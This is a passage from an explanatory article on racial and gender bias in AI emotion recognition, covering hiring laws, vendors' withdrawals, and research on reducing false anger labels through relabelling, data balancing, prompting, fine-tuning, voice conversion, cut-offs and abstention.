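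Some states and cities have added their own rules. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent before using it to analyse a video interview. Since January 2026, it has also barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, which compares how often a tool selects or highly scores people of each race and sex. The audit can show that a tool rejects Black applicants more often than others, but not whether false anger labels were the reason.

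### Companies that withdrew

Some companies have stopped selling or using emotion recognition although no law required it. Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its face-analysis service in June 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are and the difficulty of generalising from faces across regions and groups. It closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. The company kept the option of using the technology in accessibility products, such as an app that describes the world to blind people.

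The withdrawal applied to one service, so developers can still get emotion labels for photographs from general-purpose multimodal models. The Irish Times found that Microsoft was still among the companies interested in workers' moods.

HireVue, whose software many large employers use for video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said facial analysis added little to its assessments now that software had become better at analysing language. Dropping facial analysis removed one source of racial bias, but an assessment based on words can still penalise dialect. If another company switched an emotion recognition product from analysing faces to analysing words, it would be replacing a method that the EU bans in hiring with one that the ban doesn't cover.

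## What reduces the errors

Developers can try to reduce false anger labels by changing the training data, how the model learns from it, or how the system uses the model's scores. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly on gender gaps, and few report separate results for anger. No published test seems to show a large drop in false anger labels for Black people or AAVE speakers.

### Better labels

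If out-group annotators misread a community, Dorn and colleagues recommend hiring in-group annotators. However, they used their in-group labels only to test models, not to train them, so the benefit for anger recognition is unknown.

Research on toxic language detection suggests that correcting labels can reduce bias. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used GPT-3 to translate AAVE tweets labelled toxic into English more typical of white users. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, the original was relabelled as harmless. Training on the new labels reduced dialect bias much more than debiasing methods that kept the old ones. However, a translation may also remove real hostility.

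Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had more success without relabelling. They used adversarial training, which discourages a model from relying on signs of AAVE, and substantially reduced false positives on AAVE with little loss in performance. Such losses are hard to interpret because, if the test labels are also biased, a model loses points for correctly treating a friendly tweet as harmless.

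In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) checked whether annotators label men's and women's faces differently when the facial movements match. The table shows how often faces with a lowered brow were labelled angry.

| Dataset | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, human labels | 28.7% | 11.2% |
| RAF-DB | 29.5% | 6.1% |
| ExpW | 14.5% | 12.6% |
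| KDEF, posed in a laboratory | 40.5% | 46.5% |

The differences in ExpW and KDEF were not significant. This comparison matched only one movement at a time, so the men in AffectNet and RAF-DB may also have had tighter lips or other signs of anger. But the gaps are large, and they suggest that annotators' expectations explain some of the extra anger labels on men.

Chen and Joo then used happiness to test whether a model learns such a bias. They randomly changed labels in ExpW until men and women with the same cheek and lip movements were labelled "happy" equally often. On test photographs with equal shares of happy men and women, a model trained on the original labels called women happy 5.7 percentage points more often than men. Training on the changed labels reduced the gap to 0.5 points. This is good evidence that biased labels can cause biased output. But the method deliberately makes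 some individual labels wrong, and Chen and Joo warn that training on falsified data may have legal implications.

Their alternative keeps the labels and adds a penalty during training, which pushes the model to represent two faces similarly if their muscle movements match. For anger, this reduced the gender gap from 6.4 points to 1.8, averaged over five runs. An existing method reduced it to 2.1, and results varied so much between runs that neither is clearly better. The paper gives no accuracy figures for these models, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown. Chen and Joo found no systematic racial bias in "happy" labels, but they didn't report anger labels by race.

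Developers can also keep annotators' disagreements instead of taking a vote. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that voting can make a model look wrong for choosing a label that as many listeners chose as the "correct" one. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. If three AAVE speakers and nine other people labelled the training tweets, the nine could outvote the three. With separate predictions, a developer could use only the three AAVE speakers' predicted labels for AAVE messages. Nobody seems to have measured whether this reduces false anger labels on AAVE.

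### Balancing the training data

A model may misread a group because it has seen too few examples. In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023) trained a model repeatedly, varying the number of faces from one racial group from none to twice as many as from each of the other groups.

On CAFE, a small collection of children's posed expressions, the F1 score for the varied group rose by 27.2 points on average as the data approached balance. Most of the improvement was in neutral, sad and frightened faces. The model also labelled the groups with each emotion at more similar rates. However, the comparison started with no faces from the varied group, so the improvement may come from having any examples rather than from equal numbers.

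Balancing the number of images from each group made little difference on AffectNet. When one group's share was varied and the other groups had 3,500 images each, F1 stayed around 55%. Anger scores improved only when there were more East Asian faces than faces from any other single group, and the improvement was temporary.

Fan and colleagues suggest annotator bias as one explanation, since most of AffectNet's images had only one annotator each. Adding more Black faces won't help if annotators misread those faces too. The experiment balanced only the total number of faces. A dataset can have equal numbers of Black and white faces even if most of the Black faces are angry and most of the white faces are happy. Preventing a model from using race as a clue to anger would require similar proportions of each emotion in both groups.

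### Instructions, examples and retraining

The simplest remedy for a language model is to tell it to be fair. Herbert and colleagues tested the instruction "Disregard any gender bias you have" on Mistral-7B, using captions that differed only in the person's gender. They compared it with three other methods, including a pair of examples with the same emotions for a man and a woman, and a prompt that asked the model to explain its reasoning.

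The fourth method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The researchers took 100 captions, made a gender-swapped version of each, and kept the emotion labels the same. They then made ten copies of each caption with the labels in different orders, so that the model wouldn't learn the order.

The table shows chi-square tests comparing the labels for men and women. A larger statistic means a larger difference relative to what chance would produce.

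| Method | Emotions with a significant gender difference, out of 26 | Chi-square for anger | p-value for anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 1 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Examples | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reduce bias and prompting doesn't, but they found almost no bias to reduce. With 26 tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The original prompt produced one, for pleasure. If the tests were independent, an unbiased model would produce none about a quarter of the time. The experiment can't show that any method reduces bias for anger, because they found none at the start.

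Fine-tuning probably made the model treat the two versions of a caption more alike. The 26 statistics add up to about 23 for the original prompt and 8 after fine-tuning. The five significant differences that appeared with examples are also unlikely to be due to chance, so examples meant to reduce bias may have added some.

The researchers didn't compare any of the answers with the correct labels, so a model that labelled everyone angry would pass this test. The fine-tuned model gave 5.7 labels per caption instead of 3, and some of the extra labels may have been wrong.

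Dorn and colleagues also tried adding examples and step-by-step explanations to the prompts. They used tweets that had been misunderstood by co-authors who didn't speak AAVE, with explanations written by co-authors who did. The language models' overall F1 scores hardly changed, and the paper doesn't report how each prompt affected the gap in false anger labels.

A prompt can also make a model's tone more positive without making it fairer. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) tested personality instructions, such as being more or less agreeable, on several language models. The instructions changed the sentiment of what the models wrote about all groups but left the gaps between groups mostly unchanged. Similarly, an instruction to "assume good intentions" might reduce anger labels for everyone but still leave one group with twice as many false ones as the others.

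The most direct evidence on AAVE comes from Latimer, the GPT-4o-mini variant in the Los Angeles audit. Its developers fine-tuned it on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Latimer |
|---|---|---|
| False anger labels, ratio of AAVE to GAE | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| False disgust labels, ratio of AAVE to GAE | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Missed joy, ratio of AAVE to GAE | 4.0 | 3.5 |
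| Average F1 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Dorn and colleagues see this as evidence that inclusive fine-tuning improves fairness, but the improvement for anger is tiny. Judging by their figures, Latimer wrongly labelled about 19% of calm AAVE tweets angry, compared with about 21% for GPT-4o-mini. The difference is about five tweets in the sample and could easily be due to chance. Latimer was also slightly less accurate overall. Its training texts weren't labelled for emotion, so the result provides little evidence of what fine-tuning on in-group anger labels would achieve.

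### Changing the speaker's voice

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CO-VADA*, used voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like a different speaker while trying to keep the words and emotion. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an emotion model on the original recordings, but stop early, when it has learned mainly the easiest patterns.
2. For each emotion, divide the recordings into those the model finds easy and those it finds hard.
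3. Convert each easy recording to the voice of someone from the hard half.
4. Train a new model on the original and converted recordings together.

If most of the angry recordings are of men, the early model will probably recognise anger more easily in men than in women. Converting some of the men's recordings to women's voices gives the new model more examples of angry-sounding women. The method doesn't require labels for the speakers' gender or race.

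The researchers tested the method on deliberately unbalanced data. In CREMA-D, for example, one training set had 240 recordings of angry men and 12 of angry women. The table shows the gender gaps before and after, where 0 means no gap.

| Emotion | Gap in the share of real emotion caught | Gap in how often the model gives the label |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.278 → 0.233 | 0.103 → 0.082 |
| Fear | 0.279 → 0.229 | 0.130 → 0.103 |
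| Neutral | 0.293 → 0.247 | 0.105 → 0.080 |
| Anger | 0.277 → 0.270 | 0.097 → 0.104 |

Overall F1 was almost unchanged, at 0.651 before conversion and 0.653 after. But for anger, F1 fell slightly, one gap barely changed and the other grew, so the paper's claim of consistent reductions across emotions doesn't hold for anger. Conversion may have weakened the harshness that makes a voice sound angry, though the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't report false positive rates.

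Converting randomly paired recordings reduced the overall gap in emotion detection to 0.240, so most of the benefit came from the conversion itself. Tsai and colleagues also report improvements by race and age, but give no separate results for anger.

Upadhyay and colleagues had better results for anger when they adapted an English system to Mandarin. They trained the system to hide the speaker's gender in both languages, instead of correcting only for the English data. Its score on Mandarin anger rose from 58% to 68% for men and fell from 72% to 70% for women. The gap in equalised odds fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The overall score fell only from 76.5% to 75.3%, but both figures are higher than the separate scores for men and women, which would require an unusual mix of recordings, so the true drop in performance is uncertain.

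### Separate cut-offs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. In the earlier example of a livelier group, a voice system with a cut-off of 0.50 labelled about 31% of calm speakers angry. Suppose angry speakers in that group have an average score of 0.70, with the same spread as the calm ones. Raising the group's cut-off to 0.65 would cut the share of calm speakers labelled angry to about 2%, but it would raise the share of angry speakers the system missed from about 2% to 31%.

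Chen and Joo used separate cut-offs for men and women in software that detects a lowered brow. With a single cut-off, the software was right for 85.4% of men and 92.8% of women. With separate cut-offs, the figures were 85.7% and 85.5%. The gap nearly disappeared, almost entirely because the software became less accurate for women.

Separate cut-offs also require the system to know each person's group. A call centre would have to ask callers their race or guess it from their voices, and European law treats race as sensitive data. US federal law has barred employers since 1991 from using different cut-offs by race or sex on hiring and promotion tests. Lawyers could dispute whether an anger score from a video interview counts as a test, but an employer who set a higher anger cut-off for Black applicants would run a serious legal risk.

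Using dialect instead of race avoids some of these problems, since dialect affects what the words mean. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) describes a system with a specialised classifier for AAVE. The system still misread some neutral uses of "ass" and the n-word, and it made mistakes when its dialect detector wrongly identified a tweet as AAVE. People also switch between dialects, sometimes in the same conversation.

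### When fairness measures conflict

Even a developer who could choose any cut-offs would have to decide which errors to equalise. Precision depends on how common anger is:

precision = *p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *p* is the share of people who are angry, *c* is the share of that anger the system catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another are angry. The table shows three ways to make the system "fair".

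| What is equal | Group | Anger caught | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger caught and false positive rate | 10% angry | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| | 30% angry | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Anger caught and precision | 10% angry | 80% | 2.6% | 77% |
| | 30% angry | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| False positive rate and precision | 10% angry | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| | 30% angry | 21% | 10% | 47% |

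If one group is angry more often than the other, a system that makes any false positives cannot equalise its false positive rate, its precision and the share of real anger it catches across both groups. The developer can equalise the first two only by missing far more anger in one group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in 2017 for tools that predict reoffending.

The conflict affects real audits, because the annotators in Los Angeles found much more anger in the tweets high in AAVE than in the others. Large errors are still not justified, since a more accurate system also has smaller gaps between groups. If the system caught 95% of the anger and had a false positive rate of 1% in both groups, precision would be 91% in one group and 98% in the other.

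False positive rates should usually take priority when an anger label can lead to punishment, because they measure how often calm people in each group are labelled angry. Precision is more useful to a moderator deciding how far to trust a flag.

### Abstaining and reporting cues

A system can decline to label a message when the model isn't confident. This usually improves average accuracy, but it may not help the group with the most errors. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this approach on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, none of them about emotion. When the system abstained on half the cases in one language task, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, but from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. In a test on hair colour, accuracy for the lowest group fell as the system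 abstained more.

Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen the gap between groups if most of its errors about one group are made with high confidence. Suppose a text system wrongly labels 100 of 1,000 calm GAE messages angry, 80 of them with low confidence. It also mislabels 250 of 1,000 calm AAVE messages, but only 50 with low confidence, because it treats some swear words as clear signs of anger. If it abstains on the low-confidence cases, 20 false labels remain in GAE and 200 in AAVE. Both groups have fewer errors, but the ratio between them rises from 2.5 to 10.

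Abstention can also fail in the opposite way. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models are often less certain about under-represented groups, so people have to judge more of those groups' cases without the software's help. Those people may be biased too. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when they first trained models to be similarly accurate across groups. That approach requires knowing people's groups during training, and it uses abstention to supplement other remedies rather than replace them.

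Systems can also report only the cues they detect, such as "lowered brow" or "raised voice", without claiming what the person feels. However, software can detect cues unequally too, as the brow detector did for men and women. A manager might also treat a correct report, such as "contains profanity" for a friendly AAVE message, as evidence of anger.

### Whether to correct a system or not use it

Some critics argue that none of these remedies is enough when inferring emotion from expressions is unsound. If a scowl is only weak evidence of anger, a system that reads scowls equally badly for everyone is fair in one sense but still shouldn't affect anyone's job. Dorn and colleagues urge practitioners to consider whether they need emotion detection at all.

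*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) shows why equal treatment isn't enough. The study gave models photographs of people and asked questions about them in hiring, legal and healthcare scenarios. The models routinely inferred qualifications, illness or threat from a face instead of declining to answer. The weakest model did this for 99% of the questions that a photograph couldn't answer. A test that measured only gaps between groups could have given such a model a good score if it made unsupported judgments about every group equally often.

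This is a strong argument against using faces to decide whether applicants or suspects are angry. It applies less to a tool people use to check how an email might sound before they send it. Researchers can test the tool on readers, including AAVE speakers for emails in AAVE. The writer chooses to use it, knows what they meant, and can ignore a bad suggestion.

A limited use like this makes testing possible, but the developer would still need to measure the rate of false anger labels in each group of users, set an acceptable limit in advance, and withdraw the feature if the rate exceeded that limit. Consent also has to be voluntary. An employee who could lose their job for refusing voice monitoring is less free to decline than someone checking their own email.
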